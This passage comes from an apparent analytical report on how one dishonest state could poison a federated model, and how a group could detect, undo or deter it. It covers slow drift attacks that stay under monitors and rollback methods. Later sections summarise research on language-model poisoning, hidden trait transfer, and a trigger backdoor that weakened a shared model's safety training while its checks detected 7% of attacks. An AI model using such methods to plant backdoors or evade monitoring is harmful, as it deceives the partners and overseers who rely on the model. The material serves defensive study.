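| 0.50 hours | 14 rounds | 10 rounds | 0.5 hours |
| 0.25 hours | 55 rounds | 31 rounds | 0.8 hours |
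| 0.10 hours | 345 rounds | 111 rounds | 1.1 hours |
| 0.05 hours | 1,380 rounds | 243 rounds | 1.2 hours |

The slowest attack does the most damage before the alarm, and both of the slower attacks raise the baseline by more than the 1.0 hour that hides the tankers. A coordinator also would not know the size of the push in advance. A monitor tuned to half an hour would take about 440 rounds to detect a push of 0.05, and by then the baseline would be 2.2 hours too high.

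The limit in the drift formula still applies. If honest countries close a tenth of the gap each round, a push of 0.05 hours never raises the baseline by more than 0.06.

Rounds may also be far apart. A reference document from Tapestry (2026) describes sites that train for hundreds or thousands of steps before each exchange. At one exchange a day, 243 rounds take eight months. A run with 128 exchanges, like the DiLoCo run, would end before the alarm, and the baseline would have risen by 0.64 hours.

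If secure aggregation hides the separate updates, the coordinator can still monitor their average. Averaging reduces one country's push to a tenth of its size but reduces the noise only by a factor of about three, so by the formula, detection takes ten times as long.

All these delays assume that the coordinator knows the honest level and that it stays put. In a real group it would have to choose between several imperfect references:

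- **The group's average.** Country A, with its true 7.0 hours, sets off the alarm almost at once.
- **The country's own first rounds.** A country that lies from the beginning never departs from them. The estimate is also rough. After 25 rounds its typical error is a fifth of σ, large enough to trigger alarms against an honest country or to hide a small push.
- **A running average of the country's reports.** This follows honest change but also follows a slow liar. If the average closes a tenth of the gap per round and the country raises its reports by 0.01 hours each time, the average trails by only 0.1 hours. After 300 rounds the reports have gone from 4.0 to 7.0, and a monitor that subtracts 0.25 each round has probably not reacted.

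An alarm gives the group a reason to examine a country's records, but even a correct alarm is not proof of guilt, because it does not show why the country's reports changed.

### Why subtracting an update is not enough

Once the group has decided that some updates were false, it needs to repair the model. The simplest way is to return to a version from before the attack. A cumulative sum helps to date the start of the attack, which was probably around the last round in which the sum was zero. But returning to an earlier version also discards everything the model learned from the honest countries after that point, which may be most of the training if the attack was slow.

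The coordinator might instead subtract the false update's share and keep the rest. This fails because the other countries have since trained on the model that contained it. Suppose the tenth country once sends an update of +5.0 hours, which raises the baseline from 4.0 to 4.5. All ten countries then train honestly for ten rounds, each time closing a tenth of the remaining gap to 4.0, and the baseline falls to 4.17. If the coordinator now subtracts the original 0.5, it gets 3.67, a third of an hour too low, because the later updates had already removed most of the error.

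Subtracting a false update from a neural network can leave an error in any direction, because later updates may have corrected the false one, built on it or adjusted other weights to fit it. If the group uses the current model to filter new records, a biased version has also changed which records the honest countries trained on, and subtracting the false update does not restore the records that were rejected.

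The reliable way to undo the damage is to return to the version of the model before the first false update and repeat all later rounds without the dishonest country. Every honest country has to repeat its training for those rounds, with data it may no longer have. The new model also loses whatever was true in the dishonest country's records.

### Recovery from stored updates

*FedRecover* (2022) reduces this cost by letting the coordinator estimate most of the repeated updates. During the original training it stores each shared model and each participant's update. During recovery it asks what an honest participant would have sent from the corrected model:

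estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

*H* has the same meaning as in FLDetector, and the coordinator estimates it from the differences between models and updates in recent rounds.

For the one-number baseline, the estimate is exact. When the baseline was biased to 4.5, a country with a true average of 4.0 sent −0.05. The recovered baseline is 0.5 lower and *H* is −0.1, so the estimate is −0.05 + (−0.1 × −0.5) = 0, which is what the country would send at 4.0. In a neural network, *H* changes with the model's parameters, so errors build up. FedRecover therefore has participants compute real updates at the start, at intervals and at the end. If the honest countries did this for the first 10 of 128 rounds and every tenth round after that, they would repeat about 21 rounds, a sixth of the work.

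The coordinator needs a lot of storage for this. A model of 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving the model and ten updates in each of 128 rounds takes about 200 terabytes, which is within reach of a national computing centre. Privacy is the harder obstacle, because members would have to let the coordinator keep their individual updates for the whole run.

The group also has to know whose updates to leave out. FLForensics, from *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, starts from a case that the finished model misclassified and searches stored models for the participants responsible. On colour photographs, it flagged no honest participants. A version that used only the misclassified case flagged more than a tenth of them (at least eight), because their updates also pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The group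 would have such a case if a navy caught a tanker that the detector had passed. Country A's true records would have helped the tanker through, so the tracing would need a good way to tell A from B.

### Review and rollback in Project Tapestry

At Project Tapestry's workshop in May 2026, its architecture co-lead Dean Wampler discussed how members could review, audit and version contributions. According to the AI Alliance, his ideas included keeping a history of all updates, rolling back individual ones, and modelling review rights on those of the maintainers who approve changes to open-source software.

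Model updates are harder to review and undo than changes to software. A maintainer can read a change to a program line by line, but nobody can read billions of changed weights, so reviewers would have to judge an update by testing the model. Removing an old change from a program often visibly breaks the parts that depend on it, whereas a neural network would keep giving answers after an old update was removed, and some of them would be wrong. Rolling back a single update therefore requires something like FedRecover, and the workshop report does not describe a method.

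Tapestry's prototype code has a coordinator that can reject low-quality updates and cap any one participant's influence. The cap would add nothing in a group that already weights its members equally. The prototype runs on a tiny language model, and its documentation states that it does not provide governance for production use.

Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models at the university MBZUAI, urged the workshop to trace where a model's behaviour comes from. If a government later wants to audit a body of data or remove its influence, developers must be able to connect stored versions of the model to the data used to train them. The project has since made a provisional work group responsible for provenance, and its plan for autumn 2026 was to turn a first set of data requirements into rules that partners can sign.

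Such records would show which rounds to repeat after a poisoning, so repair would take much less work. They would not reveal the poisoning itself, because each partner keeps its data locally and writes its own description of their origin and quality. If a ministry falsified port records, their origin would still be fully traceable.

If Tapestry's coordinator rolls back the shared model, the members' adapted versions still contain the bias, so each member has to decide whether to rebuild its own.

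## Checking inputs and making honesty pay

The defences in the last two sections judge a country by the updates it sends. A group could also ask each country for evidence of how it produced them. Suppose a ministry edits its port records so that the average silence rises from 4.0 to 7.0 hours, and the national computing centre trains correctly on the edited records. The table lists three claims the country might have to prove, and whether this ministry would pass each check.

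| Claim | Evidence | Would the ministry pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The update is within agreed limits | A cryptographic proof | Yes, if each round of training moves the model only a little |
| The update came from the agreed training on data fixed in advance | A repeat of part of the training, or a signed report from secure hardware | Yes |
| The data are true | Inspections and independent measurements | Only if they miss the false records |

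### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from checking individual updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes how each participant can still prove that its hidden update passes a public test, such as a limit on the update's length or on its distance from a reference update.

The system relies on secret sharing. Suppose a country wants to hide the number 5 from three partners. It picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives each partner one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. A single value fits any number of lines, so it reveals nothing about the 5, but any two partners could combine their values to find the line and recover the 5.

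Partners can also add shares without revealing the secrets. If a second country hides the number 4 with the line 4 − x, the partners receive 3, 2 and 1. Each partner adds its two shares, which gives 11, 13 and 15. These lie on a line whose value at zero is 9, the sum of the two hidden numbers. A real system uses curves instead of straight lines, so that more partners would have to conspire to uncover a secret.

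A round of EIFFeL has three main steps:

1. Each participant splits its update into shares, along with a proof that the update passes the test. It sends every other participant one share of each.
2. The others check their shares of the proof and send short summaries to the coordinator. It can work out from these whether the update passed, even if some of the participants lie.
3. The coordinator excludes the updates that failed. The participants add up their shares of the rest, and the coordinator reconstructs only the total.

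The stated guarantee covers up to two dishonest members in a group of ten or twelve. A government that directed three of twelve members would exceed that limit.

In a simulation with 100 participants, a tenth of them dishonest, one round took 2.4 seconds for a small model that reads handwritten digits, and each participant exchanged about 13 megabytes. For an image model with 273,000 weights, a round took 20.5 seconds and each participant exchanged 132 megabytes. These figures depend on heavy compression of each update, to 1,000 numbers for the first model and 10,000 for the second. The compression lowered the second model's accuracy by about 7 per cent.

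The work of checking grows with the size of the update, the number of participants and the number of dishonest participants the system must tolerate. Ten countries guarding against one dishonest member would therefore need about a hundredth of the work for each number in the update. Even so, checking a model of 72 billion weights without compression would take roughly 10 terabytes of traffic per country per round, about 70 times the size of the model.

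EIFFeL removes part of the conflict between privacy and detection, but only for tests applied to one update at a time, which rules out the median and Krum. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 public images to set the limits for their tests, so a group of states would again have to agree on reference data.

Passing the test shows only that the country stayed within its allowance, which a low-and-slow attacker also does in every round. The ministry would pass if its false records moved the model by only 0.3 hours at a time.

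### Proving that the training took place

Before training starts, a country can publish a hash of its data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. This commits the country to that data without revealing it. The country then has to show that its update came from training on that data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem for developers who train a model alone. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the verifier can then run several tests.

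The most reliable check is to repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results. They will differ slightly because computers do not round numbers the same way every time. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only a few stretches.

A cheaper test exploits the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For any text in the training data, the verifier computes

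memorisation = average error on texts the model never saw − error on this text

The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model was due to train on the text. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the text or made up the checkpoint.

The hash of the data also determines the order in which the model trains on them. A developer who later swapped the data would get a different order, which would not match the checkpoints. This makes it harder to invent records that produce a chosen update, because the country has to commit to the records before it knows what weights the model will have when it trains on them.

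Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on three models with up to a billion. Checking one per cent of the data took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training. The tests could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training. A country that merely overstated its number of voyages would therefore risk being caught, but it could avoid this by inventing the extra voyages and training on them.

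Secret additions to the training data are harder to find, because a verifier cannot test whether a model has memorized texts that the verifier doesn't know about. Repeating the stretch of training that used the added data does reveal them, but Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition in a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method cannot yet detect backdoors.

Federated learning suits this approach in one respect, because without secure aggregation the coordinator already has checkpoints from before and after each country's local training: the shared model it sent out and the version that came back. If a country sent false updates in all 128 rounds of a run, repeating any one round would expose it, as long as the falsification changed the update by more than the normal variation between computers. If it cheated in only one round, repeating five rounds chosen at random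 would catch it only about 4 per cent of the time. Low-and-slow attacks that use false updates are therefore the easiest kind to catch this way, and repeating five rounds takes only about 4 per cent of the country's original computation.

With a working proof of training, a dishonest state could cheat only by training on false data. In the one-number detector, it would then need implausible records to hide its tankers. But limiting it to false data would do little to stop it on a route that only its own ships use.

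The main obstacle is privacy, because the verifier has to see the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, but leave the details to future work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes similar checks for a public body that licenses training data, predicts that commercial developers will hesitate to reveal their weights.

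### Trusted hardware and what states might accept

Secure hardware could provide similar evidence without repeated training. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with the key. This process, called attestation, lets others verify which program ran. If the program also hashes its input and output, the signature ties an update to the committed data.

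The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. Some member states will suspect whichever country designed or manufactured it, and each computing centre keeps its chips in its own building, where engineers could tamper with them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how rival states could check each other's large AI projects. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and they describe six methods that could each work largely on its own:

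- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Some chips already have the kinds of security features needed. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all the hardware methods until much more research is done. Insecure chips might need replacing, and the external devices would need small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their success would depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

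The methods apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They might suit a large language model built by many countries, but a shipping detector would probably be far too small. They are meant to show which data, code and models a state used. A chip can correctly attest that a computing centre trained on the ministry's file even if the ministry put false data in it.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, five of which, including satellite images and customs data, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Inspections need the country's permission, and Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may see them as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. They expect a government's willingness to allow inspections to depend partly on how much it distrusts other governments and how dangerous it thinks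 AI is.

Both papers deal with agreements to limit dangerous AI. Rivals might accept intrusive checks to avoid a catastrophe, as they did in nuclear arms control. They have much less reason to accept such checks for a shared shipping model.

### Checking whether the data are true

Official guidance on AI data focuses on where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends tracking the origin of data and using digital signatures. These measures protect honest records from outsiders, but if the ministry signs its own false figure, the signature is still valid.

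To check whether a record is true, the group needs evidence that the ministry does not control. Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent in economics, where researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and found a mismatch that suggested the growth figures were exaggerated. Such a mismatch does not prove exaggeration, because an economy can also grow by using energy more efficiently.

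Shipping records are easier to check, because a voyage leaves traces in several places. A neighbour's receivers may pick up the same ship, the port of arrival has its own log, and satellites can detect both radio signals and hulls. If the ministry added three hours to every voyage, one well-documented voyage could expose it. If it falsified only the 5 per cent of records that concern its tankers, inspectors would do better to start with the tankers, because they would have to check 59 random voyages for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record.

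To detect whether a country has left out true records, inspectors use the opposite check. They choose voyages from an independent list, such as a neighbour's port log, and ask the country to show that its committed data contain them. A hash tree, which Choi and colleagues recommend for limited disclosure, lets the country reveal one record and prove that it belonged to the committed set. If the country had dropped half its voyages, ten random requests would almost certainly include one it could not meet.

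Both checks need independent evidence about the waters in question. On a remote route there may be none, and an unusual country may be the only one with receivers there. The satellite operator could also lie, so the group would want more than one source.

Some claims can't be checked against physical evidence. Radar can show that a ship was present while its transmitter was silent, but not whether the crew was hiding from pirates or from customs officers. The problem is worse for the other subjects in RAND's Indo-Pacific proposal. For example, no sensor can measure whether an online post is disinformation.

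Insiders could fill some of these gaps, since somebody in the ministry has to edit the records. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people shared 83 million dollars after Merrill Lynch paid 415 million to settle charges over its use of customers' money. An official who exposes a ministry takes a greater risk than a bank employee does, because the official's employer is the state, which also controls the police.

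### When lying pays

A state that might get caught has to weigh that risk against what it would gain. The group can deter it if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit recognises the lie × penalty > gain

Suppose a lie gains the country 10 units a year, the group audits each member with a 5 per cent chance each year, and an audit detects a false report half the time. The chance of catching the country in a given year is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the penalty must exceed 10 / 0.025 = 400 to deter the lie. If the country lies every year for ten years, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 22 per cent, but it also collects the gain in each of those years.

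This calculation assumes that audits never accuse an honest country. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive a more general condition:

smallest penalty that deters = gain / (chance of penalising a liar − chance of penalising an honest member)

If audits wrongly accuse honest countries 10 per cent of the time, the difference falls to 0.025 − 0.005 = 0.02, and the penalty must exceed 500. An honest country would then lose an average of 2.5 units a year in wrongful penalties. If audits accuse honest and dishonest countries equally often, no penalty, however large, deters cheating. This happens when an auditor sees the same reports from a country with real pirates and a country that invented its pirates.

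Penalties can also be too high. Kim and colleagues define a second threshold, above which useful cooperation stops being worth the risk. They state that this threshold is never lower than the smallest penalty that deters. However, one step of their proof allows the range between the two to be empty, so a suitable penalty may not exist.

In the simulation, average welfare, a measure of how much the participants really benefited, was 0.95 when everyone cooperated and 0.33 when 30 per cent tried to game the system. Making penalties five times as strong raised average welfare only from 0.32 to 0.34. These numbers come from a simplified model of participants' choices, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real group.

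Rewards can make things worse if they depend on the wrong test. Kim and colleagues simulated 30 participants training a model to recognise ten kinds of clothing, with a public test that covered five of them. When 30 per cent of participants neglected the other five kinds to do well on the public test, the model's score on that test rose from 86.8 to 97.2 per cent and its overall accuracy improved slightly, but its accuracy on the neglected kinds fell from 89.8 to 86.2 per cent. Paying members according to the public test would have rewarded those that caused this drop.

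They also propose choosing whom to audit by repeatedly adding the participant whose audit would reduce the risk most. Under certain conditions, this achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction. Ten countries hardly need this shortcut, because if they can carry out two audits a year, there are only 45 pairs to compare. Estimating how much each audit would reduce the risk is harder.

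### Competitors that gain from each other's errors

A country may have a reason to lie even if it has no tankers to hide. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, consider participants that compete outside the model, such as companies with similar products. Each wants to estimate an average as accurately as possible and wants the others to get it wrong:

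reward = average squared error of the others − λ × own squared error

where λ sets how much the participant cares about its own accuracy.

A participant can lie and then correct for the lie in its own copy of the result. If the tenth country reports 7.0 hours instead of its true 4.0, the shared baseline rises to 4.3. The country knows both figures, so it can calculate (43 − 7 + 4) / 10 = 4.0 and use that baseline at home. A strategic nation could use the same correction to keep catching smugglers in its own ports, at least when the model is this simple.

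Dorner and colleagues proved that a competition of this kind has no stable outcome in which lying stays limited. As long as participants give any weight to the shared result, at least one of them gains by distorting it more.

Their remedy is a payment. Each participant pays *C* times the squared distance between its report and the group's average, and the others share the money equally. Suppose one of ten countries adds *b* hours to its report. On average, the lie has two effects:

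- It shifts the baseline by b/10, so the others' squared error rises by b²/100. This is the country's gain.
- It raises the country's net payment by 0.8 × C × b².

A country therefore loses more than it gains by lying whenever *C* is above 1/80 (0.0125). At exactly that rate, a country that reports 14.0 hours instead of 4.0 gains 1.0 and pays 1.0. For *N* participants, the rate must exceed 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1), so it can be lower in a larger group.

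The result assumes that participants value money and accuracy on the same scale, and that their lies don't draw on any knowledge of the right answer beyond their own records. It also assumes that honest differences between participants are random, so that nobody expects to be the outlier. Under these assumptions, honest participants pay nothing on average, but a country whose waters are permanently different would pay in every round even if it reported honestly.

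For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar result only for participants that add random noise. They left out lies that always push in one direction because these are much harder to analyse, so the proof does not cover a low-and-slow attack. In experiments with handwritten characters and tweets, a third of the participants could add noise to their updates. Once the payment rate was high enough, they did best by adding almost none. On the handwriting task, most honest participants paid little compared with the harm the payments deterred.

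In *FedThief*, Zhang and Ye (2025) tested a similar competitor in neural networks. The attackers send distorted updates to damage the shared model, while they train private models on their true data and combine these with what they learn from the group. The experiments simulated 50 participants with similar data, of whom 20 or 40 per cent were attackers working together.

The attackers usually ended up with a better model than everyone else. They still paid a price, as one of the attacks on colour photographs shows when the coordinator used a plain average:

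| | Shared model | Attackers' own model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.3% | same as shared |
| 20% attackers | 50.8% | 53.1% |
| 40% attackers | 41.4% | 52.2% |

When 20 per cent of participants were attackers, the attackers gave up eight points of accuracy to finish two points ahead. This makes sense only for a participant that cares more about its lead than about the quality of its model. A strategic nation acting alone would also have no allies to train with.

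A group could instead stop rivals from contributing to each other's models. *FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which participants tell the coordinator who their competitors are. The coordinator then decides whose updates may contribute to whose model, so that nobody helps a competitor directly or through a third party. This would also stop poisoned updates from reaching a declared rival. But the country with the tankers wants to mislead all nine partners and would have no reason to name any of them as competitors.

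### Payments and expulsion between states

A company that breaks a contract can end up in court, but a government may refuse to pay a penalty. The group could ask every member for a deposit, but in the earlier example each would have to put down more than 400 units to deter a lie worth 10. Ten countries would tie up more than 4,000 units in total and would need a custodian they all trust.

Expulsion requires no payment, and its force as a deterrent depends on how much a country values membership. Suppose a country values membership at 10 units a year and counts each later year at nine tenths of the one before. It then loses 100 units if it is expelled for good. If an audit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a lie, the group would need a more than 20 per cent chance of auditing each country each year to deter a lie worth 10 units.

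An expelled country keeps the last model it received, and the other members lose its data. They may prefer to overlook a large member's lie, much as the FAO kept using doubtful catch figures. Kim and colleagues also show in theory how one departure can make membership less attractive to the rest and lead to more departures.

Dorner and colleagues considered a milder punishment, in which the coordinator sends a noisier result to any participant whose report looks suspicious. While using a language model to help check their proof formally, they found that it had overlooked participants that rely entirely on their own data. The noise doesn't affect these participants, so they can lie as much as they like. The corrected version assumes that every participant gives the shared result at least some weight. Expulsion has the same weakness, because it cannot deter a country that could manage without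 the model.

All these schemes can fail when the gain from poisoning comes from outside the model. If sanctioned oil is worth 1,000 units to the country with the tankers, losing a membership worth 100 would not deter that country, even if the group were certain to catch it. With the audits from the first example, the penalty would have to exceed 40,000 units.

Dorner and colleagues' payment rule can deter misreporting for a larger gain only by charging a higher rate, *C*. The country pays 80 × *C* if it reports 14.0 hours in one round to hide its tankers. If the hidden cargo is worth 1,000 units a round, *C* must exceed 12.5, a thousand times the rate that was enough between competitors. At that rate, country A, whose true average is 7.0 hours, would pay 90 units every round even if it reported truthfully. It would probably leave or start reporting 4.0 hours.

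Better evidence avoids this trade-off because it raises the chance of recognising a lie without penalising honest outliers more. It can also reduce the gain from lying. If satellite data are good enough to show that the ministry's records are false, the other nine countries may be able to use the same data to find and stop the tankers, whatever the shared baseline is.

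## One dishonest participant in a shared language model

Suppose the ten countries now train a language model together, and the tenth country and one of its neighbours claim the same island. A biased baseline would then be a slant in the model's answers, which might present one side's claim as fact or mention only one side's dead. The shipping detector had an honest average of 4.0 hours, but two claims to an island cannot be averaged, and the members would probably not agree on the correct answers for testing the model.

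The answers may also vary without any attack. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers about the war in Ukraine and found that the balance of the answers changed with the language of the question. The differences resembled those in public opinion, UN votes and aid to Ukraine, though the study did not trace them to particular training texts. A coordinator looking for one participant's influence would have to separate it from this variation.

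Updates are also harder to interpret. A site may train for 500 steps between exchanges, on text about many subjects. If 1 per cent of that text concerns the island, that 1 per cent accounts for about five steps' worth of change, spread over billions of weights.

### National perspective or poisoning

For shipping records, the reasonable test was whether a country had departed from the agreed sampling method in order to influence the model. Two cases show how hard this test is to apply to history.

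In the first case, the tenth country contributes only official accounts of its history, such as schoolbooks, speeches and state news reports. Every document is genuine. The country has kept its promise if the group asked for each government's own account, but not if it asked for a fair selection of what people in the country write. Even a fair selection would be almost as one-sided, though, if critics cannot publish there.

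Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *State media control influences large language models* that a state affects what a model learns from the open web by adding its own writing and censoring other writing. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning but say it does not require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

In the second case, the country adds many copies of documents that support its position. Say it has 1,000 documents about the island, 700 of which support the official position. If it enters each of those 700 ten times, their share rises from 70 per cent to 96 per cent (7,000 of 7,300). Giving every country equal weight does not prevent this, because the copies change the balance within one country's contribution.

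Submitting duplicate text is easier to call poisoning, since the copies add no new information and only make one view count for more. The group can also remove duplicates without judging anybody's history. But many copies have innocent origins. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state-media articles from two large sets of web text prepared for training language models. The makers of those sets had removed duplicates within each part but not across the whole. Removing duplicates across the whole would have left 58 million articles.

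State-written text also spreads beyond state outlets. Waight and colleagues compared a public training set with Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part. Matches appeared in 3 to 24 per cent of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

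A state could therefore influence the shared model by planting text on web pages that honest members train on. It might be able to do this on sites it does not own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a method for measuring how much of this text survives crawling and filtering. The surviving text could affect several countries' updates, so limiting the weight of the dishonest country's own updates would not stop it.

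Small languages are more exposed because less other text exists in them. State media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages that Li, Haider and colleagues examined and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, compared with 0.2 per cent of the Chinese ones. State media also supplied 7.7 per cent of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of these came from outlets classed as editorially independent. A large share of state media therefore does not by itself show that a government controls the message.

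The balance can also shift when independent outlets withdraw. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the last part of the rise mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025.

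A group could avoid some of these disputes by leaving contested history to each member's own version of the model, which Project Tapestry allows. The tenth country's version could then present its official history without affecting anyone else's. But the shared base would still have learned something about the island from ordinary text, so members that used it without further training would get whatever answer that text made most likely.

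### Broad bias from one-sided text

Waight and colleagues tested whether state-scripted news changes a model's opinions. They took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights and little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates
- a random sample of other Chinese web text

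They then gave each version standard training in English to answer questions, and compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model. All three sets made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited "people's democracy".

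This is the kind of broad bias a strategic nation might want, and it appeared in ordinary answers without a trigger. It also survived the later training in English. However, the further training used one kind of text at a time, with no other participants to counteract the bias.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. On a companion site, Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators, who did not know which language an answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken largely in that country alone, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These are correlations, and text can favour a government for reasons other than control of the press.

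Other evidence suggests that competing text makes a large difference. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes further training in which some of the text contained false facts, for instance that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The study measured how often the model came to prefer the false answer:

| False share of the training text | Model prefers the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
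| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | over 55% |

If one of ten countries supplied a tenth of the text on a well-covered subject, these figures suggest it would change few answers. It could change many more answers on a subject few others write about, much as it could bias the shipping detector on a route only its own ships use. The comparison is rough, because mixing documents in one training run differs from averaging ten countries' updates.

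Models tended to keep the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch quickly to the false one. The one-number baseline drifts a little every round, so a coordinator can extrapolate its path, but repeated tests of a language model might show nothing until shortly before the answer changed.

### The 250-document result

Much less poison can plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

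The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The absolute number of poisoned documents also mattered most in smaller tests, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests.

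The result does not mean that 250 documents could make a model favour one country's history. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean text does little to contradict it, whereas a claim about an island competes with everything else the model reads on the subject. This may be why the share of false text mattered so much in *Layer of Truth*.

All the poisoned training was also centralised. If one country in ten had the 250 documents, averaging would reduce their effect on the shared model in each round, but the other nine would have no text that opposed the trigger. These experiments do not show which would matter more. A planted behaviour can fade, though, because the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain the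 pattern.

### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

In the attacks described so far, a reader could in principle find the poison by reading the documents. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which the training data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. They told one language model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

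The original effect is fragile and largely failed to appear when the two models came from different families. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a medium number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's own weights.

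The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. When training and testing both used the default instructions, a model trained on numbers from a model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers. When the test used no instructions, it mentioned them in 13 per cent, slightly more than the untrained model's 9 per cent. Countries that train all the weights of a shared base model therefore face little risk from this version of the attack.

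Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger successor in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that referred to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, with entries such as a temperature conversion. Models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on it.

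The next table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the target when asked for its favourite in a category such as religions or countries. After training on clean data, it almost never did.

| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
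| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even with information about the target and how the attack worked, the filter flagged at most 6 per cent of the poisoned entries. For a group of states, this weakens the case for inspecting documents. An inspector could read a country's whole contribution, find every answer correct, and still miss the bias.

However, the main tests used datasets made up entirely of poisoned answers. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage that were poisoned, unlike in the 250-document experiments. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Honest members' data would therefore dilute the attack. The researchers also mostly measured which favourites a model named, which is very different from measuring how it describes a war.

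### An attack on a shared model's safety training

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the experiment closest to the case of one dishonest country. Several participants trained a shared language model from separate locations, and one tried to weaken its safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The coordinator checked for updates that did worse on ordinary tasks and for models that answered harmful test questions.

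The checks caught simple versions of the attack. Tang and colleagues then designed a backdoor to make the shared model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Across three widely used models, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the checks had a detection rate of 7 per cent. Performance on ordinary tasks did not suffer.

This is direct evidence that a single participant can corrupt a shared language model despite sensible checks. It concerns a hidden behaviour, which a test can miss if it does not include the trigger. A tendency to favour one country's claims has to appear in ordinary answers to influence people, so testers are more likely to see it. They would then have to decide whether it was wrong, which is already clear when a model helps with a plainly harmful request.

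### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

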